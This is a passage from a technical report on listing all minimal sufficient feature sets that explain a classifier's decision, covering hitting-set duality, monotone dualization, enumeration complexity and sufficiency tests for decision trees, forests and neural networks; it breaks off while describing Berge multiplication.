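# Listing every minimal set of input features that fixes a model's decision: when it is feasible

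## Minimal sufficient feature sets and what it means to list them all

A classifier is a function that assigns a class to every input, such as "accept" or "reject" to a loan application. A *minimal sufficient feature set* for one such decision is a group of the input's values that guarantees the output regardless of the other values, and that no longer does so if any value is removed from the group. Researchers in formal explainable AI, who look for explanations backed by proofs, compute these sets to explain why a model gave a particular output. A single decision usually has several minimal sufficient sets and can have exponentially many. This report covers when a computer can list all of them in reasonable time.

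Listing explanations is a version of the problem of listing all the minimal hitting sets of a hypergraph. A hypergraph is a finite set of points together with a family of its subsets, called edges, and a hitting set is a set of points that contains at least one point from every edge. Complexity theorists have worked on this problem, also called dualization, for decades.

### Definitions

A model has m features, numbered 1 to m. Feature i takes values in a domain Dᵢ, and the feature space 𝔽 is the set of all combinations, D₁ × … × Dₘ. A classifier is a function κ from 𝔽 to a finite set of classes. An instance is one input v = (v₁, …, vₘ) together with its class c = κ(v). Everything that follows concerns one instance at a time.

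A set S of features is **sufficient** for the instance if

> for every x in 𝔽: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = c.

A sufficient set is **minimal** if no proper subset of it is sufficient. The set of all features is always sufficient, so at least one minimal sufficient set exists. A minimal sufficient set need not have the fewest features possible. *EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) gives a four-feature model in which the input 1111 has the minimal sufficient sets {1,2} and {1,3,4}.

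A set Y of features is **contrastive** if changing the features in Y, and nothing else, can alter the output:

> there is an x in 𝔽 with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c.

A **minimal contrastive set** is a contrastive set that contains no smaller contrastive set. A set Y is contrastive if at least one change to its features changes the output, even if other changes to those features do not.

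*A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) illustrates both notions with a loan example. A bank accepts applicants who are employed and either male or property owners. Alice is employed, but she is not male and rents a flat in the city centre, so the bank rejects her. Her gender and lack of property are together sufficient for the rejection, whatever her employment status and address. Each is also a minimal contrastive set on its own, because changing either one would get her the loan.

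Minimal sufficient feature sets have several names in the literature. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) uses "sufficient reason" for what earlier work called a PI-explanation (PI for prime implicant), and other papers use "abductive explanation", or AXp. A minimal contrastive set is called a "contrastive explanation", or CXp. Some papers also use "sufficient reason" for sets that need not be minimal, as Arenas and colleagues point out, so it is worth checking each paper's definition.

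The requirement "for every x in 𝔽" is also strict because it includes combinations of values that never occur. Liu and Lorini give the example of inputs that are both male and pregnant. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023) acknowledge in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* that such inputs make sufficient sets longer than a human reader would like. Someone who knows the constraints can replace 𝔽 with the set of inputs that can occur. More sets are then sufficient, and the minimal ones can be smaller, while the duality and monotonicity proved below still hold.

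One small model will serve as the example throughout. It has four yes/no features, and its output is 1 exactly when (x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄). The instance is 1111, with output 1. With only sixteen subsets of features, a full check by hand is possible:

| Size | Sufficient | Not sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | ∅ |
| 1 | none | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} |
| 2 | {1,2}, {3,4} | {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3}, {2,4} |
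| 3 | all four sets | none |
| 4 | {1,2,3,4} | none |

The set {1,3} is not sufficient because the input 1010 agrees with the instance on features 1 and 3 but has output 0. The other mixed pairs fail in the same way. Every set of three features contains {1,2} or {3,4}, so it is not minimal. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore {1,2} and {3,4}. Changing a single feature, or features 1 and 2 together, leaves one of these pairs intact, so the output stays 1. Changing the output to 0 requires changing at least one feature in each pair, so the minimal contrastive sets are {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3} and {2,4}.

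### Why one set is not enough

The most practical reason for wanting the whole list is that someone who sees only one set can miss what another would show. Darwiche and Hirth describe a college-admission classifier that admits applicants with good grades who also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Gender and hometown are protected features, which a decision should not depend on. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam, is not male, and comes from a rich hometown. Her admission has two minimal sufficient sets, {grades, exam} and {grades, hometown}.

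The classifier is biased, since of two women with good grades who failed the exam, it admits the one from the rich hometown and rejects the other. An auditor who sees only the first set would miss this. Lisa's own admission is unbiased, because her grades and exam result would have got her in from any hometown, but an auditor who sees only the second set might call it biased. Darwiche and Hirth prove that, in general, a decision is biased, meaning that changing protected features alone could flip it, exactly when *every* one of its minimal sufficient sets contains a protected feature. They also prove that a classifier makes at least one biased decision, and so counts as biased, exactly when *some* decision has a minimal sufficient set containing a protected feature.

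To check a single decision for bias, an auditor only needs to test whether the unprotected features, all taken together, are sufficient. To show that the classifier is biased, one minimal sufficient set containing a protected feature is enough, but the auditor doesn't know beforehand where in the list it is. Ruling out such a set for a decision means accounting for the entire list, and even then the classifier may still be biased. In the same admission example, an applicant with poor grades who passed the exam has exactly one minimal sufficient set, {grades}, which contains no protected feature.

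A list can also look complete when it is not. Some older algorithms work from a prime implicant cover, a set of conditions that together describe the classifier but may omit redundant ones. Darwiche and Hirth give the example of the function (X and Z) or (Y and not Z), with all three features true. The minimal sufficient sets are {X,Z} and {X,Y}. The condition "X and Y" is redundant in the formula, so a cover can omit it, and an algorithm that uses that cover will miss the explanation {X,Y}.

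The second reason to list every minimal sufficient set is to count how many contain each feature. Yu and colleagues define a feature's *formal feature attribution* as the share of these sets that contain it. They compute it for a boosted tree model (many small decision trees whose scores are added together) that predicts whether someone earns under 50,000 dollars. For one person, the complete list is {education, working hours} and {education, marital status}, so education scores 1, working hours and marital status score ½ each, and every other feature scores 0. LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods that rely on sampled inputs, both gave weight to the person's family relationship, which is in neither set, and neither ranked education highest.

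*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) calls this share an unbiased measure of influence. It is unbiased in the sense that it favors no explanation over another, but it is one of several possible measures. Yu and colleagues themselves raise the objection that membership in a set of two should count for more than membership in a set of ten, and offer a variant in which each set contributes one divided by its size. The choice of measure can change how features rank. In a loan example from *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023), the applicant's age appears in two of three minimal sufficient sets. The Deegan–Packel index, which also divides by size, ranks age strictly first. The responsibility index considers only the smallest set containing a feature, and it ranks age equal to every other feature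 except the loan's purpose, which scores lower. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) surveys a family of such indices from cooperative game theory.

So the full list does not determine which count to use, but an incomplete list can make the count wrong. In the four-feature example, each feature belongs to one of the two sets and scores ½. A program that stopped after finding {1,2} would report scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0.

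### The hitting-set duality

In the four-feature example, the two families determine each other. A set that meets both {1,2} and {3,4} needs a feature from each, so the minimal such sets are {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3} and {2,4}, which are the minimal contrastive sets. Conversely, a set that meets all four of those pairs must contain 3 and 4 if it lacks feature 1, because it has to meet {1,3} and {1,4}. The same holds if it lacks feature 2. Any hitting set of the four pairs therefore contains {1,2} or {3,4}, and those two are the minimal ones.

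In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) showed that the minimal sufficient sets are always the minimal hitting sets of the minimal contrastive sets, and vice versa. They treated the instance's values as removable clauses in an inconsistent formula and cited Raymond Reiter's 1980s theorem on diagnosing faulty systems. A short direct proof needs two facts. F denotes the set of all features.

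1. *Growing a sufficient set keeps it sufficient.* If S is sufficient and T contains S, then every input that agrees with v on T also agrees with v on S, so it has class c.
2. *Y is contrastive exactly when F∖Y is not sufficient.* Each of these statements says that some input agrees with v outside Y and has a different class.

Suppose S is sufficient and Y is contrastive. If they shared no feature, S would lie inside F∖Y, which would then be sufficient by fact 1, contradicting fact 2. So every sufficient set shares a feature with every contrastive set. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, its complement F∖S is contrastive by fact 2 and contains a minimal contrastive set, which shares no feature with S. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the hitting sets of the family of minimal contrastive sets, and the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets.

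For the reverse direction, Y is contrastive exactly when F∖Y is not sufficient. This happens exactly when F∖Y contains no minimal sufficient set, or equivalently, when Y intersects every minimal sufficient set. The proof does not depend on the type of model κ.

If the classifier is not constant, a feature that belongs to every minimal sufficient set forms a minimal contrastive set by itself. In the income example, education is in both minimal sufficient sets, so changing only education, to some other level, must flip the prediction. The survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) also includes the result that a feature occurs in some minimal sufficient set exactly when it occurs in some minimal contrastive set. In one direction, this is because removing a feature i from a minimal sufficient set S leaves a set that is no longer sufficient, and which therefore shares no feature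 with some minimal contrastive set Y. But S itself shares a feature with Y, so that feature must be i.

The features need not be yes/no. Cuartas Granada and colleagues explain why a finite automaton, a machine that reads a word letter by letter, rejects the word *accc*. The only four-letter words it accepts are *abcd*, *bcda*, *bccc*, and *ab* followed by any letter from *c* to *z* and then *e*. With letter positions as features, the minimal sufficient sets for the rejection are {1,2} and {1,4}. The minimal contrastive sets are {1}, since changing the first letter can give *bccc*, and {2,4}, since changing the second and fourth letters can give *abcd*. Each family again consists of the minimal hitting sets of the other.

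An instance can have far more minimal sufficient sets than minimal contrastive sets. For example, suppose a model has forty yes/no features grouped into twenty pairs, and outputs 1 if every pair contains at least one 1, and 0 otherwise. When all the features are 1, setting both features of any pair to 0 flips the output, so there are twenty minimal contrastive sets. A minimal sufficient set contains one feature from each pair, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 of them. Even with a complete list of one family, listing the other can therefore take much more work.

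### Monotone functions, lattices and dualization

Let f(S) be 1 if S is sufficient and 0 if it is not. By Fact 1 above, f(S) ≤ f(T) whenever S lies inside T, so adding features never changes f from 1 to 0. A yes/no function with this property is called **monotone**. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) states the underlying identity that the inputs agreeing with v on both S and T are exactly those agreeing with v on S ∪ T, so fixing another feature never adds inputs to check.

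The function f is monotone for every classifier, even when the classifier itself is not. For example, the exclusive-or of two features is not monotone. Its output changes whenever either feature flips, so {1,2} is the only sufficient set, and f is still monotone.

The **minimal true points** of a monotone function are the lowest points where it equals 1, and its **maximal false points** are the highest points where it equals 0. For f, the minimal true points are the minimal sufficient sets. The maximal false points are the maximal insufficient sets, which by fact 2 are the complements of the minimal contrastive sets. Both families describe the boundary between sufficient and insufficient sets, one from above and the other from below.

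We can draw the sixteen subsets from the running example in five rows, with ∅ at the bottom, then the four single features, the six pairs, the four triples, and the full set at the top. A line joins two sets when one has exactly one feature more than the other. The subsets form a **lattice**, an ordered collection in which any two elements have a least upper bound (their *join*, here the union) and a greatest lower bound (their *meet*, here the intersection). The function f divides the diagram in two, with seven subsets above the cut and nine below.

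An element of a finite lattice is **join-irreducible** if it is not the join of elements strictly below it. In the drawing, a join-irreducible element has exactly one line going down, and a **meet-irreducible** element has exactly one line going up. Among the subsets of four features, the join-irreducibles are the four single features and the meet-irreducibles are the four triples. Every finite lattice can be rebuilt from its irreducible elements and the order among them (Babin and Kuznetsov, 2015, *Dualization in Lattices Given by Ordered Sets of Irreducibles*). This description is very compact, since m single features stand for 2ᵐ subsets.

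Some collections of possible explanations exclude certain subsets of the features. For example, if anyone who cites an applicant's exact salary must also cite the salary bracket, no explanation can include the exact salary without the bracket. Elbassioni (2020), in *On Dualization over Distributive Lattices*, gives an example of such an order on four points, in which including 4 requires 2, and including 3 requires both 1 and 2. Eight sets satisfy these rules: ∅, {1}, {2}, {1,2}, {2,4}, {1,2,3}, {1,2,4} and {1,2,3,4}. They form a lattice under union and intersection, with four join-irreducibles, {1}, {2}, {2,4} and {1,2,3}, one for each point.

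This lattice is **distributive**, which means that x ∧ (y ∨ z) = (x ∧ y) ∨ (x ∧ z) for all elements, where ∧ is meet and ∨ is join. By Birkhoff's representation theorem, every finite distributive lattice arises in this way, as the downward-closed sets of some ordered collection of points. The smallest lattices that are not distributive have five elements. One of them has a bottom, a top, and three elements a, b and c between them, none of which is above another. In that lattice, a ∧ (b ∨ c) = a ∧ top = a, but (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ c) = bottom ∨ bottom = bottom.

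**Dualization** is the task of computing all the maximal false points of a monotone function from its minimal true points, or the reverse. In the eight-element lattice, suppose the minimal true points are {1,2} and {2,4}. The elements above neither are ∅, {1} and {2}, so the maximal false points are {1} and {2}. Elbassioni's caption for this example lists only {1}. On plain subsets, dualization amounts to listing minimal hitting sets, because the minimal true points are the minimal hitting sets of the complements of the maximal false points. Dualization can be much harder on lattices given only as a list of irreducibles.

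### How to measure speed when the answer is long

No algorithm can guarantee to list every minimal sufficient set in time polynomial in the size of the input, because there can be too many sets to print. The forty-feature model above fits on one line and has over a million of them, and as the number of pairs grows, the time needed to print them exceeds any polynomial bound. *From Amortized to Worst Case Delay in Enumeration Algorithms* (2021) traces the measures used instead to work by Johnson, Yannakakis and Papadimitriou in the late 1980s. Let n be the size of the input and N the number of solutions.

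**Output-polynomial time** means that the total running time is at most a polynomial in n and N together. A program may therefore take longer when there are many solutions to list, but must finish quickly when there are few. The weakness, as *Enumeration Complexity* (2023) explains, is that all the solutions may arrive at the very end, so anyone who stops the program early may have nothing.

**Incremental polynomial time** fixes this by requiring, for every k, that the first k solutions be found in time polynomial in n and k. If candidate solutions can be checked quickly, this is equivalent to having a polynomial-time algorithm that takes the instance and some solutions already found, and either produces a new one or establishes that none is left. This suits explanations, since an analyst who has five sets wants either a sixth or an assurance that there are no more.

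**Polynomial delay** is stricter because it bounds the time before the first solution and between consecutive solutions by a polynomial in n, however many solutions the algorithm has already listed.

The last two differ more than you might expect from their names. In the forty-feature example, a program that needs a millisecond for each of the 1,048,576 sets finishes in about seventeen and a half minutes. A program that needs k milliseconds to find the next set after the first k runs in incremental polynomial time, which is a respectable bound in theory, but it takes more than seventeen years to produce the full list.

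Polynomial delay implies incremental polynomial time, which implies output-polynomial time. *Enumeration Complexity* reports that no natural problem is known to be solvable in output-polynomial time but not in incremental polynomial time, so in practice the two classes tend to coincide.

**Quasi-polynomial time**, which falls outside all three, means a running time bounded by N raised to a power that grows like a power of log N, where N now stands for the combined size of the input and output. For N = 1,024, a cubic algorithm takes about 2³⁰ steps, an N^(log₂ N) algorithm takes 2¹⁰⁰, and a 2^N algorithm takes 2¹⁰²⁴. The notion matters because the best general algorithm for listing minimal hitting sets, which Michael Fredman and Leonid Khachiyan published in 1996, runs in quasi-polynomial time.

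### Two separate sources of difficulty

Enumeration theory usually assumes that a candidate solution can be checked quickly. This assumption may fail for explanations, because checking whether a feature set is sufficient means establishing a property of the model's behaviour on a possibly vast number of inputs, and how much computation that takes depends on the model. Searching for the boundary of a monotone function, on subsets or on some other lattice, is a separate difficulty, and either can occur without the other.

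In a decision tree, one pass over the leaves determines whether a given set of features is sufficient. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows how to compute all minimal contrastive sets for a decision tree in polynomial time. The minimal sufficient sets cannot always be listed in polynomial time, because there can be exponentially many of them. Once the contrastive sets are known, listing the minimal sufficient sets is a hitting-set problem that no longer involves the model.

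The opposite case arises with an arbitrary formula built from "and", "or" and "not", and an input that makes it true. The empty set is sufficient exactly when the formula is true on every input, which no polynomial-time algorithm can decide unless P = NP. If the empty set is sufficient, it is the only minimal sufficient set, so all the difficulty lies in checking that one set rather than in searching for others.

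## Testing whether a set is sufficient and finding one minimal set

Any program that lists minimal sufficient sets needs a test for whether a set S of features is sufficient. If S is not sufficient, some input, called a *counterexample*, agrees with the instance on S but gets a different class. Most tests return a counterexample when S is not sufficient. Using a sufficiency test, a short procedure finds a first minimal sufficient set for any model.

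### The deletion procedure

The procedure tries to remove each feature once:

1. Let S be the set of all features, which is always sufficient.
2. Take the next feature i and test S without i.
3. If the smaller set is sufficient, drop i from S for good. If it is not, keep i for good.
4. Go back to step 2 until every feature has had its turn, then return S.

A model with m features needs m tests. The minimal set found can depend on the order in which the features are tested, as in the running example, where the model outputs 1 when (x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄) holds, and the instance is 1111.

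| Test | Order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Order 4, 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {2,3,4} is sufficient: drop 1 | {1,2,3} is sufficient: drop 4 |
| 2 | {3,4} is sufficient: drop 2 | {1,2} is sufficient: drop 3 |
| 3 | {4} is not: keep 3 | {1} is not: keep 2 |
| 4 | {3} is not: keep 4 | {2} is not: keep 1 |
| Result | {3,4} | {1,2} |

In this model, the first feature removed determines which minimal sufficient set remains. Removing feature 1 or 2 leaves {3,4} as the only minimal sufficient set inside S.

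Because sufficiency is monotone, the procedure needs to test each feature only once, even though S may shrink further after it decides to keep a feature. Suppose the procedure kept i because S without i failed the test. The final set is a subset of S at that point, so the final set without i is a subset of a set that is not sufficient, and is therefore not sufficient either.

Removing features one at a time can produce any minimal sufficient set M, provided the features outside M are tried first. All of these are removed, because the features that remain always include M, and then nothing in M can be removed, because M is minimal. Trying every order is still not a practical way to list the sets, because there are m! orders and many of them give the same set.

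### What one test costs

The number of tests is the same for every model, but the cost of each one varies enormously.

| Model | Cost of one sufficiency test |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | One pass over the tree |
| Linear or additive model | One minimum per free feature |
| Monotone model | Two evaluations of the model |
| Decision set or decision list | coNP-complete |
| Random forest | coNP-complete; polynomial for any fixed number of trees |
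| Neural network | coNP-complete |

*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) describes how to test sufficiency for a decision tree. The test removes every branch that contradicts a value fixed by S. The set is sufficient exactly when all the remaining leaves have the instance's class. Combined with the deletion procedure, this test finds one minimal sufficient set in polynomial time.

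A linear model adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. The sufficiency test computes the worst total that the free features can produce. Suppose a model outputs 1 when 5x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + 2x₄ is at least 5, and the instance is 1111. Fixing feature 1 alone guarantees a total of 5, so {1} is sufficient. Fixing the other three guarantees 6, so {2,3,4} is also sufficient, and it is minimal because any two of them guarantee only 4. A deletion run that starts with feature 1 drops it and returns {2,3,4}, which is three times the size of the smallest sufficient set, {1}.

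In a monotone model, raising a feature's value never lowers the output, as when a higher income never hurts a loan application. (This is a property of the classifier, unlike the monotonicity of sufficiency.) To test S, evaluate the model once with all the free features at their lowest values and once with them at their highest. If both outputs equal the instance's class, S is sufficient, because every other setting of the free features gives an output between those two.

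For classifiers in general, Cooper and Amgoud (2024) report in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that testing sufficiency is coNP-complete, assuming only that the model itself runs in polynomial time. One counterexample proves that a set is insufficient, but a proof of sufficiency has to cover every way of filling in the other features, which is in general as hard as proving that an arbitrary formula is true on every input. In practice, the test is run with a SAT solver, which searches for an assignment that satisfies a logical formula, or an SMT solver, which also handles arithmetic. The formula is satisfied by any input x that agrees with the instance on S but is given a different class by the model. A satisfying assignment is therefore a counterexample, and a proof that none exists shows that S is sufficient.

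Testing sufficiency can be hard even for models that people can read. A decision set is a collection of if-then rules with a default class for inputs that match no rule. If every rule predicts class 1 and the default is class 0, the empty set is sufficient for class 1 exactly when every possible input matches some rule. Checking this is a classic coNP-complete problem. Ordyniak and colleagues show that finding one minimal sufficient set is coNP-hard for a single decision set or decision list (the same kind of rules, tried in order), even if every rule has a bounded number of conditions.

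In a random forest, many decision trees vote. Inspecting the leaves of each tree separately no longer works, because a counterexample must reach leaves of another class in a majority of trees, and its paths through all the trees must agree on every feature. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that testing sufficiency is coNP-hard even for forests whose trees all have bounded size. Many of their hardness proofs use the problem of deciding whether a model gives every input the same class, which is the same as testing whether the empty set is sufficient. Any procedure that finds one minimal set also solves this problem, because it returns the empty set exactly when the model is constant.

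Ordyniak and colleagues also analyze how the running time depends on the number of trees. A forest can be turned into a single equivalent decision tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on, then labeling each final leaf by majority vote. Sufficiency is easy to test on this single tree, but the tree can be very large. Three trees with 100 leaves each give at most a million leaves, while ten such trees can give 10²⁰. The method therefore takes polynomial time for any fixed number of trees, with an exponent that grows with that number. They give evidence that some such growth is unavoidable if only the number of trees is kept small. The exponent no longer grows if each tree also has few leaves of one of the two classes.

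### Testing a neural network

A neural-network verifier can test whether a set is sufficient because it proves statements about all inputs in a region. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) use the example of a network with three inputs that assigns the instance (0, 1, 1) to class 2. To test {2,3}, they hold the second and third inputs at 1, let the first range from 0 to 1, and track the interval of values each unit can take. The score of class 1 lies between 15 and 22 and that of class 2 between 46 and 55. Class 2 therefore always scores higher, so {2,3} is sufficient.

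In larger networks these intervals are usually too wide, and the verifier can't conclude anything when they overlap. It then has to split the problem into cases. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) describes the usual way to do this for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with 0. The verifier picks a unit, treats "positive" and "negative" as separate cases with tighter intervals, and splits again where necessary. The number of cases can grow exponentially.

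Most of this work also uses a slightly different definition of sufficiency, in which free features may move only within a distance ε of their values in the instance. A pixel can become somewhat darker, for example, but cannot take an arbitrary value. Sufficiency remains monotone, as it does under any restriction of the feature space, but a set that is sufficient for ε = 0.25 may not be sufficient for larger changes.

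Even with this restriction, finding a minimal set takes many slow tests. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so at a minute per test, one pass of the deletion procedure can take thirteen hours. De Palma and colleagues reduce the number of tests by freeing whole blocks of features at once. If a block passes the test, the program can drop all of its features at once because of monotonicity. If the block fails, the program halves it. Once a single feature fails, the program goes back to testing one feature at a time, because more long runs of removable features are then unlikely. It also starts with the features that seem least able to change the output when they vary, since a good order tends to give smaller sets.

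The greater difficulty is that the verifier often runs out of time. De Palma and colleagues illustrate this with a nine-feature network trained on breast-cancer data. The procedure drops features 1 to 5, finds a counterexample for feature 6, times out on 7, drops 8 and times out on 9. Since it can drop a feature only with a proof, it returns {6,7,9}. That set is sufficient, but it may not be minimal, because 7 or 9 might have been removable. Existing methods can find provably minimal sets for networks with 20 to 60 ReLU units. On image networks with about 230,000 units and a limit of 60 seconds per test, the standard procedure ran for hours per image without finding a single counterexample, so timeouts were the only reason it kept any pixel.

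This is a serious defect for listing, because two sets that a program returns as different explanations might both contain the same smaller one. A timeout also gives no information about contrastive sets, whereas a completed test that finds a set insufficient shows that the features outside it form a contrastive set.

De Palma and colleagues respond by sorting the features into three groups: removable, decisive and unknown. A feature whose test times out becomes unknown, and in later tests it varies along with the removable ones. This enlarges the search region, which makes counterexamples easier to find. In the nine-feature network, the program now finds them for 6, 8 and 9, leaving only 7 unknown. The decisive and unknown features together are still sufficient. The decisive features alone, {6,8,9}, would be a minimal sufficient set if the output cannot change while the removable and unknown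 features vary, but the verifier could not determine whether this condition holds.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* speeds up the search by testing sets on a smaller network. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues build this network by merging units that behave alike and widening the output intervals to cover the error. A set that is sufficient for the merged network is sufficient for the original, but a set that fails on the merged network may still be sufficient for the original. Their program therefore computes an overly large set on a small network, then shrinks it on successively larger ones until it is minimal for the original.

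### Minimal and smallest

The deletion procedure always returns a set from which no feature can be removed without losing sufficiency, but that set may not have the fewest features possible. For linear models, the procedure always returns a smallest set if it tests features in increasing order of how far changing each one can push the score against the decision. In the linear example above, this order tests feature 1 last and returns {1}.

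Finding a smallest sufficient set is much harder for other models. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, cite two results from 2020: the problem is NP-hard for decision trees and Σ₂ᵖ-hard for neural networks. Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP, so under standard assumptions, a polynomial number of calls to a perfect verifier would not be enough to find a smallest set for a neural network.

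Neural additive models sum the outputs of small networks, each of which sees one feature. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) gives an example of such a model with two minimal sets of different sizes, which shows that a minimal set need not be a smallest one. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) report that finding a smallest set takes only a linear number of verifier calls when each small network sees one feature. They prove that the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard when the small networks may see groups of features, even groups of bounded size. This hardness does not by itself prevent a program from listing all the minimal sets, because the program does not need to start from a smallest one.

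### Changing what "sufficient" means

So far, a set has counted as sufficient only if *every* completion of the free features leaves the output unchanged. This requirement makes tests computationally demanding and explanations long, so researchers have tried several replacements. The main question for each replacement is whether the test is still monotone.

Refaeli and colleagues define a stricter condition, *strong sufficiency*, under which a free feature may take different values in different components of the model. In their example, the score is the sum of two components, one depending on features 1 and 2 and the other on features 2 and 3. The instance is (1, 0, 1) and feature 2 is free. The components contribute −2 and 3 if x₂ = 0, and 3 and −2 if x₂ = 1. The total is 1 either way, so {1,3} is sufficient. It is not strongly sufficient, because the total is −4 when x₂ is 0 in the first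 component and 1 in the second.

The program can compute the worst loss of each component separately and add the losses. S passes exactly when the sum is no greater than the score's distance from the threshold. Fixing more features cannot increase any loss, so the test is monotone and the deletion procedure works. The resulting sets are also sufficient in the ordinary sense, but they may contain features that the deletion procedure would remove if it used an ordinary test.

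Masking is a replacement test that takes much less computation. It sets every feature outside S to a fixed baseline, such as 0 or a grey pixel, runs the model once, and accepts S if the output is unchanged. A probabilistic test accepts S if the output stays the same with probability at least p when the features outside S are random.

Neither test is monotone, as a model with four yes/no features shows. Its output is 1 when x₄ = 1 and the number of 1s among x₁, x₂ and x₃ is not two. The instance is 1111, with output 1. Masking sets each free feature to 0, while the probabilistic test sets it to 0 or 1 with equal probability. Features 1, 2 and 3 are interchangeable, so a few rows cover the interesting cases.

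| Fixed features | Sufficient for every completion? | Output with the rest set to 0 | Probability of output 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {4} | no | 1 | 5/8 |
| {1,4} | no | 1 | 1/2 |
| {1,2,4} | no | 0 | 1/2 |
| {1,2,3} | no | 0 | 1/2 |
| {1,2,3,4} | yes | 1 | 1 |

With p = 0.6, the set {4} passes the probabilistic test, but adding feature 1 makes it fail. Under masking, {1,4} passes, but adding feature 2 makes it fail.

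With either test, the deletion procedure starts from all four features and tries to remove each in turn. The test fails whichever feature is removed, so the procedure returns {1,2,3,4}, although {4} alone passes. The argument for trying each feature only once no longer applies, because a set that fails can contain a smaller set that passes. To be certain that a set is minimal, a program may have to test all of its subsets.

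The duality between sufficient and contrastive sets also fails. A set is contrastive if the features outside it fail the test. Here {1}, {2}, {3} and {4} are minimal contrastive sets, and the only set that shares a feature with each of them is {1,2,3,4}. But the only minimal set that passes the test is {4}, which shares no feature with the other three. The duality does hold for this model under the strict definition, because {1,2,3,4} is both the only minimal sufficient set and the minimal hitting set of the four single features.

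Without monotonicity, finding one minimal set can be hard even when testing a set is easy. In a decision tree with independent features, the probability of keeping the output can be computed by summing over leaves. Yet Bassan, Huang and Katz cite a 2022 result that finding one minimal probabilistic set is NP-hard for decision trees, even with uniformly random inputs. Under the strict definition, the same task takes polynomial time. They also prove a similar hardness result for neural networks and tree ensembles when the probabilities come from a finite dataset, where testing a set only requires counting rows.

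They also show that averaging the probability over all instances restores monotonicity. Two inputs drawn at random from those that share given values on S get the same class with probability equal to the sum of the squared class proportions. Fixing another feature splits this group, and because squaring is convex, the average over the parts is at least as large as before. In the four-feature model, adding feature 1 to {4} raises this average from about 0.77 to 0.78, while the probability for the instance 1111 falls from 0.625 to 0.5. The deletion procedure therefore works for the averaged test, but the sets it finds describe the model as a whole rather than explain any one decision.

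### Assuming monotonicity in vision models

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses masking and assumes that it is monotone. The features are concepts such as "harbour" or "forest", which correspond to directions in the model's internal representation of an image. A program can erase a concept from that representation and have the last part of the model, the head, classify what is left. A set of concepts is sufficient if the prediction stays the same whichever of the other concepts the program erases. For a set of ten concepts from a vocabulary of 300, there are 2²⁹⁰ combinations of the other concepts to check.

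The assumption is that restoring an erased concept never turns the prediction away from the original class. Under this assumption, testing whether a set of concepts is sufficient takes one forward pass of the head, with all the other concepts erased, instead of exponentially many. If that pass predicts the original class, so does every other combination, because each can be reached by restoring concepts one by one, and each restoration preserves the prediction. The assumption also justifies the deletion procedure and the hitting-set duality, which the method uses to find many explanations per image.

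Canizales and colleagues tested how often the prediction holds as masked concepts are restored. For each model behaviour, they took the 50 explanations that applied to the most images, chose five images per explanation, and restored ten random concepts one at a time, checking the prediction after each step. For sufficient sets, the prediction stayed the same in 99 percent of the checks for a network that misclassified lakes as pasture, but in only 53 percent for one that misclassified rivers as cropland. They argue that these rates are conservative, because combinations with most concepts restored are close to the original image and would pass easily. But one failed combination shows that a set is not sufficient, and the proportion of cases that passed all ten checks cannot exceed these averages and may be lower. At least for the river images, the reported sets are better read as explanations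 under masking than as sufficient sets.

The single forward pass is more reliable for contrastive sets. Canizales and colleagues prove that it identifies the right minimal contrastive sets even when the head is not monotone. If erasing some combination of concepts within a set Y changes the prediction, those concepts form a contrastive set inside Y, so if Y is minimal, they must be all of Y. They conclude that violations of the monotonicity assumption do no harm to their algorithms for contrastive sets. That is true of an exhaustive search that works upwards from small sets, but not necessarily of the deletion procedure, which they also use to shrink contrastive sets. For example, erasing three concepts might change the prediction, and erasing any two of them might not, while erasing one particular concept alone does. The procedure would then stop at all three, even though that one concept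 is a contrastive set by itself.

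## Listing the sets when every contrastive set is known

Once a program has all the minimal contrastive sets of a decision, it no longer needs the model. It can test whether a set of features is sufficient by checking that the set shares a feature with every contrastive set on the list, and the deletion procedure then quickly finds a first minimal sufficient set. To find every minimal sufficient set, the program has to list the minimal hitting sets of a hypergraph whose edges are the minimal contrastive sets.

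In the running example, the edges are {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3} and {2,4}, and the minimal hitting sets are {1,2} and {3,4}. No known algorithm runs in output-polynomial time on every hypergraph. The main algorithms differ in how much memory they use, what they guarantee, and how soon they produce results an analyst can use.

### Berge multiplication

The simplest method processes one edge at a time. It is named after the mathematician Claude Berge, though Eiter, Makino and Gottlob (2006) cite earlier appearances of it in *Computational Aspects of Monotone Dualization*.

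1. Start with a list that contains only the empty set.
2. Take the next edge. Combine each set on the list with each feature of the edge.
3. Discard every result that contains a smaller one.
4. Go back to step 2 until no edges remain.

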